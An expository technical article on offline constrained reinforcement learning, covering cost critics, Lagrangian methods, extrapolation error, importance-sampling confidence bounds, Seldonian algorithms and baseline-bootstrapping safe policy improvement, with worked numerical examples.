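# Offline constrained reinforcement learning from fixed datasets

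## The problem: maximizing reward under a cost limit from recorded data

Offline constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule for making a sequence of decisions, from recorded data alone. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost within a limit. The cost may represent collisions, toxic doses or wear on a machine. Many papers call this safe offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and adjusting to the results, but here it cannot act until the learning is over.

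Medicine is one field where learning from recorded data is worth that handicap. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that chooses diagnostic tests and treatments. No clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but hospitals have records of treatments chosen by physicians, and a learner can train on those. This training puts nobody at risk, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The risk begins when someone deploys the policy, so the field's central question is how much we can learn about the new policy's cost from the old records before deployment.

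### The constrained decision problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the system is in some state s, the policy π picks an action a (possibly at random), and the environment returns a reward r, a cost c that is never negative, and a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If E_π stands for the average over the episodes that π would produce, the two totals of interest are

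J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t r_t ] and J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t c_t ],

and the task is to maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b, where b is the budget. Variants abound. Some papers have several costs, each with its own budget; others drop the discount and simply add up cost over an episode of limited length, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) do in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

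The constrained Markov decision process predates the interest in learning it from data. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers how to solve it by linear programming, with the control of a queue as a worked case. The linear program needs the transition probabilities, which are unknown in the offline problem. The learner instead has a dataset of records (s, a, r, c, s′) produced by a behaviour policy or, more often, a mixture of several. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, states the usual assumption that the behaviour policies are unknown. A driving log, for example, shows when the driver braked but not the probability that the same driver would have braked in the same spot on another day.

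### Expected cost and no violations

The constraint J_c(π) ≤ b limits an average, and an average can hide a great deal. Leaving discounting aside, compare two policies:

- Policy A has cost 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and cost 500 in the remaining one, so J_c = 5.
- Policy B has cost 0 in every episode, so J_c = 0.

With a budget of 10, both policies are acceptable, and if A earns slightly more reward, it solves the problem as posed. Only B satisfies a constraint that forbids every violation. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) defines a trajectory as unsafe when its own total cost exceeds the budget, and a policy as safe when its expected cost is within the budget. By these definitions, A is a safe policy even though it produces an unsafe trajectory one time in a hundred.

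Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven ways of writing the constraint, some on averages and some on probabilities, and prove how they relate. From one of their inequalities, we can tell when a limit on average cost also bounds the risk in a single episode. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step spent in a dangerous state, without discounting. The chance of ever entering such a state is then at most the expected number of such steps. So a limit of 0.05 keeps that chance to at most 5%, whereas a limit of 10 gives no useful bound. Stricter constraints usually reduce reward, which is one reason limits on the average are popular. Another is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms apply to both. Of the six offline methods in the survey's table, five limit expected cumulative cost and the sixth limits expected cost at each step.

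By late 2026, the stricter form had also become common in offline work. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the constraint at J_c(π) = 0. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero rules out even rare violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) requires a function h(s), constructed from the cost, to stay at or below zero at every state the policy visits. A policy can meet such a requirement only if it starts in a feasible state, one from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

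### Critics, visitation frequencies and the price of cost

To check J_c(π) ≤ b, a learner needs an estimate of J_c(π). The usual tool is a cost critic, a learned function Q_c(s, a) that predicts the discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A reward critic does the same for reward. The true cost function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ], with a′ chosen by π in state s′.

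To evaluate π, the learner starts from any guess for Q_c, computes the right-hand side of this equation from the recorded transitions, takes the result as its new estimate of Q_c, and repeats. (Fitted Q evaluation does each round by regression.) With ample data on every state and action, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the starting guess does not matter. Averaging Q_c over the initial states and π's first actions then gives J_c(π). The state s′ comes from the record, but π supplies the next action a′, whatever the behaviour policy did there. This lets data from one policy yield an estimate for another, but the estimate can be wrong when π chooses actions that the data rarely contain.

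The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a). These frequencies sum to 1, and J_c(π) is also the average of c under them, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 10 therefore amounts to an average cost of 1 per step. Reward and cost are both linear in d, which makes linear programming possible. Comparing d with the data distribution also shows how well the data cover a policy, which is the starting point for concentrability results.

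The constraint itself usually enters through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price per unit of cost. The learner maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over λ. For a fixed price the best policy solves an ordinary problem with reward r − λc, as Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE*, which introduces an offline algorithm of that name; the price rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while there is slack. Paternain and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this detour loses nothing: the priced problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, provided some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. The proof rests on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures, since any mixture of two achievable visitation patterns is itself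 achievable.

The best policy may need to choose between actions at random, and a fixed multiplier λ may not single out the right mixture. Take a one-step problem in which a cautious action has reward 0 and cost 0, and a bold one has reward 10 and cost 20. With a budget of 10, the best policy chooses between them by coin toss and earns 5 on average. No fixed λ singles out this policy, because the bold action looks best whenever λ is below 0.5 and the cautious one whenever it is above. Something similar happens in larger problems. In a simulated drone task from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one fixed multiplier led to about 18 times the permitted cost at the strictest limit, and another led to no cost at all. Finding a good fixed value would normally take trial runs in the environment, which the offline setting rules out. Adjusting λ during training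 avoids the trial runs, but the adjustment depends on J_c(π) − b, and the learner does not know J_c(π).

### An action nobody recorded

Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the new policy would produce. A small example shows how it affects a cost estimate. A warehouse robot passes through a corridor and a doorway, then crosses a loading bay, after which the episode ends. In the data, it always drives forward through the corridor and doorway and crosses the bay slowly, and each of these three steps costs 1. The new policy differs only in crossing the bay fast, which has a true cost of 20 but never appears in the data. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the cost budget is 10.

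| State and action under the new policy | In the data? | True future cost | Estimate, initial guess 0 | Estimate, initial guess 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay, fast | No | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Doorway, forward | Yes | 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 | 1 | 46 |
| Corridor, forward | Yes | 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1 | 1.9 | 42.4 |

No record updates the entry for the fast crossing, so it keeps its initial value. The Bellman update then carries that value back to earlier states, and a policy with a true cost of 18.1 has an estimated cost of 1.9. The error is 20 in the bay, 18 at the doorway and 16.2 in the corridor, even though the data describe the doorway and the corridor perfectly. An initial value of 50 gives the right verdict, but only by luck, because it would also rule out a fast crossing that was harmless. The estimates in both columns satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded transition, so the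 training error is zero and can't be used to detect the problem.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) analysed this failure in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and named it extrapolation error. They show that learning from a fixed batch solves an altered decision problem, in which each unrecorded action ends the episode and gives its own initial value as the reward. Their formula for the error has one term for wrongly estimated transitions and another for the discounted error of whatever follows. In the warehouse, the first term is zero at the doorway and in the corridor, so all the error there comes from the second. A neural network extrapolates an unrecorded action's value from similar actions in the data instead of keeping its initial value, and the result can be arbitrarily bad if there are no similar actions. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*,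 Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) state that the training objective is reliable only where the learned policy chooses as the behaviour policy did, but a better policy must choose differently in at least some situations.

An online learner would discover the mistake by crossing the bay fast once and observing the result. An offline learner can't try the crossing, so the mistake remains. Fujimoto and colleagues measured how such mistakes affect reward on a simulated one-legged robot, using a standard algorithm called DDPG. In the most informative of three tests, two copies of the algorithm trained on an identical stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that generated it. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In another test, the learner received a million transitions from an expert, drifted towards actions the expert never took, and failed to learn the task.

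Unfamiliar states cause a further problem, because one unusual action can take the policy to states the data don't cover. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Suppose the imitating policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, and an episode lasts H steps. If the policy could also train on the states it reaches itself, the bound on its expected number of mistakes would grow as Hε. With the fixed data it grows as H²ε, since after a first mistake the policy may keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions are 1 and 100. These are worst cases, and many tasks let a policy recover, but they show that high accuracy on the recorded states is weak evidence of how the policy will perform over a whole episode.

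### Why errors in cost do different damage

Reward and cost follow the same Bellman equation, but the learner uses their estimates differently. To choose between two actions by reward, it needs only their order. If the true values are 5 and 7 and the critic overestimates both by 3, the learner still makes the same choice. Cost is compared with a fixed limit, so an error of the same size can change the result. For example, a policy with true cost 12 and estimated cost 9 passes a limit of 10. Lee and colleagues motivate their algorithm by noting that wrong reward estimates can still lead to a better policy, whereas the constraint relies on the estimated cost itself.

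A reward error that is the same for every action doesn't change how the actions rank, but reward errors are rarely uniform, and maximizing reward favors actions whose rewards the critic overestimates. When the learner uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, it ranks actions by r − λc, so the size of a reward error matters too. Still, a reward error alone can at worst produce a policy that performs poorly, while a cost error can lead to deploying a policy that violates the cost limit.

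Costs are never negative, so a table of cost estimates that starts at zero gives every unrecorded action the lowest possible cost. Staying close to the data is also not enough to keep a policy within budget. In randomly generated problems with a budget of 0.1, Lee and colleagues collected data with a policy whose true cost was 0.11. The methods that stayed close to that policy without any extra caution about cost violated the budget badly.

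### Choosing among many candidates

Choosing among trained policies adds another source of error, even if every estimate is unbiased. Developers usually train many policies, with different algorithms and settings, and choose among them using off-policy evaluation (estimating a policy's reward or cost from other policies' data). *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this practice as standard.

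Suppose there are 20 candidate policies, each with a true expected cost of 12, and the budget is 10, so none should pass. Each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A candidate appears safe if its error is −2 or lower, one standard deviation below the mean, which happens with probability about 0.16. The chance that all 20 appear unsafe is 0.84 to the 20th power, or about 3%, so at least one appears safe about 97% of the time. On average, about three appear safe and the lowest estimate is about 8.3, so a developer who looks only at the candidate with the lowest estimate sees a policy comfortably within budget.

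More accurate estimates only partly solve the problem. Halving the standard deviation to 1 lowers the chance from 97% to 37%, but testing 100 candidates instead of 20 raises it back to 90%. The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect, because policies evaluated on the same dataset share some of their errors. If all 20 errors were identical, the chance would be 16% instead of 97%. But the example also understates the problem by leaving out reward. When policies with higher cost also have higher reward, as they often do, a developer who picks the highest-reward candidate among those that appear safe will tend to favour the ones that passed by mistake.

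Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general phenomenon in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when no single estimate is biased. The same effect occurs when choosing single actions. *GEM* (2026) concerns policies that sample several possible actions and execute the one with the highest score. Sampling more actions makes it more likely that one with a spuriously high score is chosen.

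The natural remedy is to test the chosen policy again on data that were not used to choose it. This works well in the example because the errors are pure noise, and a policy with true cost 12 passes a fresh test only 16% of the time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that retesting can fail when the estimates come from a fitted model with systematic errors. The paper simulates assigning refugees to cities in a setting built so that no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. Model-based evaluation still reported stable gains of around 60%, and the paper's theoretical examples show that spurious gains can persist even when training and test data are separate. One cause is regularization, the standard device against overfitting, which pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce.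 A regularized cost critic would therefore tend to underestimate the cost of exactly those policies that the data cover least.

Such estimates can still be correct. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with the researchers behind one of the original refugee-matching studies, those researchers established gains using a method that requires no model of the outcomes. It reweights the recorded outcomes by how likely each policy was to choose the recorded action. The reweighted average is unbiased on held-out data, but the method requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. Over long sequences of decisions, the weights also multiply, which can make the estimate too noisy to use.

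## 2000–2021: Testing a policy statistically before deployment

The reweighting method from the refugee-matching example is called importance sampling. Statisticians had long used it to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) showed how to apply it to sequences of decisions, and much of the statistical testing of untried policies builds on their estimators.

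### Reweighting recorded trajectories

Let β be the behaviour policy, τ a recorded trajectory of H steps, and C(τ) its total cost. The probability that π produces τ is the probability of the starting state, times π(a_t | s_t) at every step, times the environment's transition probability at every step. The probability under β has the same form, with β in place of π. When we divide one by the other, the starting state and the transitions cancel, because the environment is the same in both cases. What remains is the trajectory's weight,

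w(τ) = Π π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t), the product running over the H steps.

Nobody needs to know how the environment works to compute this, only how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions. The estimate of J_c(π) is the plain average of w(τ)C(τ) over the dataset, and it is unbiased:

E_β[w C] = Σ Pr_β(τ) × (Pr_π(τ) / Pr_β(τ)) × C(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) C(τ) = J_c(π).

For a one-step example, suppose braking has a cost of 1 and not braking has a cost of 6. The recorded driver braked 80% of the time, and the new policy would brake half the time. Braking records get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the other records get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 6 = 3.5, which is the new policy's true expected cost.

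The proof requires β to have a nonzero probability of taking every action that π takes, because the sum runs only over trajectories that β can produce. In the warehouse example from the previous section, every recorded trajectory crosses the loading bay slowly, and the new policy never crosses it slowly. All the weights are therefore zero, and the estimated cost is 0, although the policy's true cost is 18.1.

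Several variants reduce the noise. A cost at step 3 can't depend on what the policy does at step 15, so per-decision importance sampling weights each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step. Precup and colleagues prove that this is still unbiased. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which introduces some bias but stops a single huge weight from dominating. On 100 randomly generated decision problems, the ordinary estimator was slow and noisy, and the weighted one did much better. Tree backup, a fourth method, was the most accurate over the longer run. It doesn't use β's probabilities, and it fills in the actions that β did not take with the current value estimates, much as a critic does.

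The doubly robust estimator combines weights with a critic. With ρ_t for the single ratio π(a_t | s_t)/β(a_t | s_t), and V_c(s) for the average of Q_c(s, a) over π's actions, it works backwards from the end of a trajectory:

D_t = V_c(s_t) + ρ_t (c_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q_c(s_t, a_t)).

On average, ρ_t Q_c(s_t, a_t) equals V_c(s_t), so the critic's errors cancel and the estimate stays unbiased even with a bad critic, provided that β is known and the critic is fitted on separate data. With a good critic, the bracket is small, so the weights multiply a small correction instead of the whole cost. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also derive confidence intervals for the estimator, but note that strict ones are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient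 Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the estimator and report squared errors that are often orders of magnitude below those of earlier methods.

### From an estimate to a confidence limit

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one dataset. A certificate needs a limit that holds with a stated probability. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for n independent values between 0 and M: with probability at least 1 − δ,

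true mean ≥ sample mean − M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The trouble is M. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and collected 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps from a standard toy problem, a car that must climb out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. They computed 95% lower limits in four ways:

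| Bound | What it depends on | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value, whole sample | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Values after cutting off the tail | 0.154 |

The return can't be negative, so the first two limits are useless. The fourth replaces every weighted return above a threshold with the threshold. This can only lower the mean, so a valid lower limit for the trimmed values is also valid for the original ones. A high threshold leaves the range large, while a low one lowers the mean too much. In this problem the best threshold was around 100. The proof requires a threshold chosen independently of the values it trims, so the method chooses it using a twentieth of the data and computes the limit on the rest.

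A cost constraint requires an upper limit, and trimming can make that limit invalid, as *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out. Trimming lowers the mean, so an upper limit on the trimmed costs may lie below the true cost. One solution is to work with C_max − C(τ), the difference between the highest possible cost of an episode and its actual cost. This difference is never negative, and a lower limit L on its average under π gives J_c(π) ≤ C_max − L. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower limit remains valid when π takes actions that β never took, because the missing trajectories contribute nothing to the estimate. Here, contributing nothing is equivalent to costing C_max, so the unrecorded crossing in the warehouse example now counts as the worst case instead of as free.

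This approach loses precision. Suppose C_max is 200, the budget is 10 and the policy's true cost is 6. The average unspent amount is then 194, and certifying the policy requires a lower limit of at least 190. Trimming and sampling error together can therefore lower the limit by at most 4, or 2% of the scale. In the car problem, the best limit was 3.7% of the scale below the sample mean, with 100,000 trajectories.

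A second test used a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which a policy chose between two classes of advertisement for 20 steps. The old policy received about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower limit on the new policy's performance reached 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement, and with 5 million it reached 0.0803. That much data is realistic for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few hospitals could supply it.

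### What twenty steps do to the weights

Those numbers depend on how closely the two policies agree. Suppose π always takes one action, and β takes that action half the time. A recorded 20-step trajectory that matches π throughout has weight 2^20, about 1.05 million, and every other trajectory has weight zero. Roughly one trajectory in a million matches. A dataset of 100,000 trajectories contains no match about 91% of the time, and then the estimated cost is zero. If it contains one, the estimate is more than ten times that trajectory's cost. The estimate's average over all possible datasets is correct, as the proof shows, but no single dataset of this size gives a useful answer.

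To bring Hoeffding's error term down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, we need n = M² ln(20) / (2 × 0.1²) trajectories. If we could run π itself, M would be 1 and 150 trajectories would be enough. With M = 2^20, we need about 1.6 × 10^14, or 160 trillion. The empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance, reduces this to roughly a billion. In this example, the matching trajectories are a fair sample of what π would do, so 150 of them would be enough. But even a method that used them perfectly would need about 157 million recorded trajectories to collect that many.

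Importance weights can be very large even in short episodes. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* gives an example with ten steps and action probabilities just above 0.1, where weights can reach the order of 10^10. Per-decision weighting makes early costs easier to estimate, but the weight on a collision at step 20 is still the product of all twenty ratios. Staying close to β keeps the weights small. If no ratio exceeds 1.1, the largest 20-step weight is 6.7, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 6,800 trajectories. Importance sampling can therefore certify modest changes to an existing policy over long episodes, or large changes over a few steps.

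### Searching on one part of the data and testing on the rest

An algorithm must find a policy as well as evaluate it, and the policy that wins a search tends to look better than it is. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses this by splitting the data. The algorithm uses one fifth to search for a single candidate, favouring policies that it predicts will pass the later safety test. It can limit the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, which keeps the candidate from differing too much from the old policy. It uses the other four fifths to test the candidate once. If the lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance is below the required level, the algorithm returns no policy.

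The paper compares three ways to compute the limit. The trimmed concentration bound above makes no false assumption about the distribution of the weighted returns. Student's t-test assumes that their average is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. On simulated heavy-tailed values, with a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, and the bootstrap erred about 5% of the time. However, the concentration bound needs more data. In the car problem it allowed a safe improvement with 900 trajectories, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50 in a version that gathers new data as it runs. Across the paper's three test problems, the algorithms wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency from bootstrap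 limits, which it calls approximate.

The approximation can be dangerous for costs. In the 20-step example with no matching trajectory in the data, the weighted costs are all zero, so their average and standard deviation are also zero, and a t-test gives an upper limit of zero on the cost. Because of the heavy tail, the t-test is conservative for rewards but unsafe for costs, unless the user works with the unspent amount as above.

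Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned the scheme into a general recipe. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if the user can define a measure g of undesirable behaviour and the algorithm a, given data D, satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With g(π) = J_c(π) − b, this certifies that the cost stays within budget. As before, the typical algorithm selects a candidate on one part of the data, runs a safety test on the rest, and returns "no solution found" if the test fails. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as exact normality. In a simulated regression problem with a fairness constraint, the strict version needed around 300,000 data points before it returned a solution more often than not, while the quasi-Seldonian version, which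 used a t-test, needed around 10,000.

The probability in this definition is over datasets, and "no solution found" counts as safe. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee therefore does not mean that a returned policy has a 95% chance of being within budget. For example, an algorithm could return no solution for 94% of datasets, a policy that violates the constraint for 5%, and one that satisfies it for 1%. This algorithm would meet the definition, even though five out of six of the policies it returned would violate the constraint.

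The paper's reinforcement learning experiment concerns type 1 diabetes. People with the condition inject insulin before meals, and too large a dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The policy sets the dose, a detailed metabolic simulator models the patient, and each trajectory is one day. The constraint is that low blood sugar, with heavy penalties for severe cases, must not become more prevalent than under the initial policy. The comparison algorithm uses importance sampling to pick the policy with the best estimated return, which already includes a penalty for low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

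Two features of the design explain how so little data could be enough. First, the user supplies a short list of candidates, so the algorithm can test each one on all the data instead of splitting it, and it divides the permitted error among the tests. Second, each candidate is a distribution over dosing policies, and the data consist of days on which a policy was drawn at random from the initial distribution. Each day's weight is therefore a single ratio, the probability of drawing that day's policy under the new distribution divided by its probability under the initial one. Because this weight is not a product over time, the horizon problem does not arise. However, the method requires data collected in this way, and ordinary treatment records are not. The algorithm is also quasi-Seldonian because it uses t-tests, and zero failures in 200 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of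 up to about 1.5%.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same test to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, they train a model to be helpful under a limit on harmfulness and release it only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts. No unsafe model passed in 30 trials. The test needs no importance weights because the trained model can answer those prompts itself. However, harmfulness is measured only by the score of a cost model learned from human preferences.

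### Falling back on the behaviour policy

Other methods avoid trajectory weights and test in each state whether the data justify a change. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If a pair appears fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the behaviour policy. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

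In a state where the behaviour policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the data might contain 400, 250 and 3 examples of them. With a threshold of N = 50 examples, the third action keeps its probability of 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two looks better in a model estimated from the data. If no action in a state reaches the threshold, the policy there does not change.

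The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N) ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement),

where V_max bounds the size of any return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. No term grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the planning horizon and hold V_max fixed, the error grows only linearly with it. The constants are another matter. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the first term comes to about 573 V_max/√N. Two policies' returns can differ by at most 2V_max, so the first term exceeds the largest possible difference unless N is above roughly 82,000 examples per state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues accordingly treat N as a setting to tune.

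The practical case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. The researchers generated a random dataset, trained a policy with each algorithm and computed its true performance, repeating this 100,000 times. They measured average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. On a five-by-five grid and on random decision problems, baseline bootstrapping beat the existing algorithms on both measures, including the importance-sampling approach of *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. A relaxed variant lets the policy take a poorly recorded action less often than the behaviour policy did, but never more often. It has no guarantee, but it was even safer in the experiments.

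Two follow-ups loosened the requirements. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the threshold with a limit on how much the policy can change in each state. The changes in action probabilities, each multiplied by the uncertainty about that action, may add up to at most ε, so the policy can still change the probabilities of uncertain actions slightly and those of well-known actions much more. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the behaviour policy from the data instead of assuming it is known. They prove that a guarantee still holds and find little loss of performance.

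### One guarantee for each objective

In all of this work on bootstrapping, "safe" means that reward does not fall. A policy could meet that standard and double its collisions. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, give every objective its own guarantee, with costs entering as negative rewards. The user assigns a weight to each objective, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted sum within the soft allowance ε. In every state it must also satisfy one extra condition per objective k,

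Σ_a π(a | s) A_k(s, a) ≥ 0,

where A_k(s, a) is the estimated advantage of action a: how much better objective k turns out if the agent takes a once and then follows the behaviour policy, compared with following the behaviour policy from the start. Each state thus poses a small linear program. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no objective falls below its value under the behaviour policy by more than εV_max/(1 − γ).

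This compares π with the behaviour policy, whereas a budget is an absolute number. A remark in the paper explains how to check π against a budget. The behaviour policy generated the data, so its cost is easy to bound from its trajectories without any weights. Suppose that cost is at most 12, the model predicts that π saves 4, and the error in the predicted saving is at most 1.5. Then π costs at most 12 − 4 + 1.5 = 9.5 and passes a budget of 10. If this bound exceeds the budget, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

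Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random ten-by-ten grids in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid pits, using datasets of 10 to 2,000 recorded trajectories. A run failed if the new policy was worse than the behaviour policy on either objective. Maximizing the weighted sum alone often failed, regardless of dataset size. Adding the advantage conditions without the allowance ε still often failed on small datasets. The full method and a multi-objective version of the importance-sampling approach both kept failures below the permitted 10%, but the full method improved more on the behaviour policy when both were well tuned. The theorem explains little of this success, because with γ = 0.99 it allows losses of 1, 10 and 100 times V_max for the three values of ε in the experiment (0.01, 0.1 and 1).

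The second test used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The algorithm chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One objective was survival, and the other penalized any treatment with fewer than ten examples in a given patient state. With all the user's weight on survival, doubly robust estimates on held-out patients came out as follows:

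| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| With advantage conditions only | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| Full method | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Importance-sampling version | 65.95 | 13.37 |

The estimate of 97.68 deserves the least trust because it belongs to the policy that relies most on treatments the data barely cover. In 722 of the 750 patient states, clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. A policy trained for survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states, about half the time in large doses. When the user weighted both objectives equally, the full method recommended them in 93, with an estimated survival return of 86.77. Satija and colleagues caution that all these figures are estimates from other policies' data and do not show that any of the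 policies is ready for use on patients.

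## 2019: Learning under constraints from a fixed batch

The previous section's statistical tests evaluate a policy once, after the search for it has ended. A method that weights cost with a Lagrange multiplier needs an estimate of J_c(π) during the search, because each update to the multiplier depends on it. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced an algorithm that computes this estimate for each policy it learns, using a cost critic instead of importance weights. The paper described the algorithm as the first of its kind.

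### A game between a policy and a price

The algorithm treats the Lagrangian L(π, λ), the reward minus λ times the overspending, as the payoff in a repeated game. One player chooses the policy and wants L to be high. The other chooses the multiplier λ, between 0 and a cap B, and wants L to be low. (The paper writes the objective as a cost c to minimize and the constraint cost as g, so its policy player minimizes c + λg. This is the same as maximizing r − λc in the notation used here.)

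*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scheme to train classifiers under fairness constraints. Such a constraint can be checked by running the classifier on the training data. In reinforcement learning, a new policy would have led to different states from those recorded, so checking its cost requires off-policy evaluation.

Round t of the game has five steps:

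1. The policy player learns π_t, the best policy for the reward r − λ_t c. This is an ordinary offline problem without a constraint.
2. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates J_r(π_t) and J_c(π_t).
3. The algorithm adds π_t to a mixture π̂, which gives equal weight to every policy so far, and averages all the prices so far into λ̂.
4. It learns one more policy π̃, the best one at the price λ̂, and evaluates that too. The duality gap is L(π̃, λ̂) − min_λ L(π̂, λ), the total that the two players could still gain by deviating from the averages. If the gap is at most a tolerance ω, the algorithm returns π̂ and stops.
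5. Otherwise it updates the price and starts the next round.

With a single constraint and z = (estimated J_c(π_t)) − b, the update is

λ_{t+1} = B λ_t e^{ηz} / (λ_t e^{ηz} + B − λ_t),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the latest policy overspends and never leaves the range from 0 to B. The paper prints the exponent as −ηz, which would lower the price of a violated constraint, but the game requires the plus sign. The rule is a no-regret update: over many rounds, its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed price in hindsight. From this property Le and colleagues prove that the gap falls to ω within 16B²C_max² ln(m + 1)/ω² rounds, where m is the number of constraints and C_max bounds the total cost.

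### Why the result is a mixture

Consider again the one-step problem with a cautious action (reward 0, cost 0), a bold action (reward 10, cost 20) and a budget of 10. Let B = 2 and η = 0.01. The price starts in the middle of its range, at 1, where the bold action is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and the policy player prefers caution. Caution leaves the budget unspent, so the price falls, and after 11 rounds it is just below 0.5. The bold action now looks best, the price goes back up to 0.54, and from then on the two actions alternate. After 200 rounds the mixture holds 95 bold policies and 105 cautious ones. Its expected cost is 9.5 and its reward 4.75, against an optimum of 5, and the gap is about 0.57. (The worst-case formula would allow about 55,000 rounds for that.)

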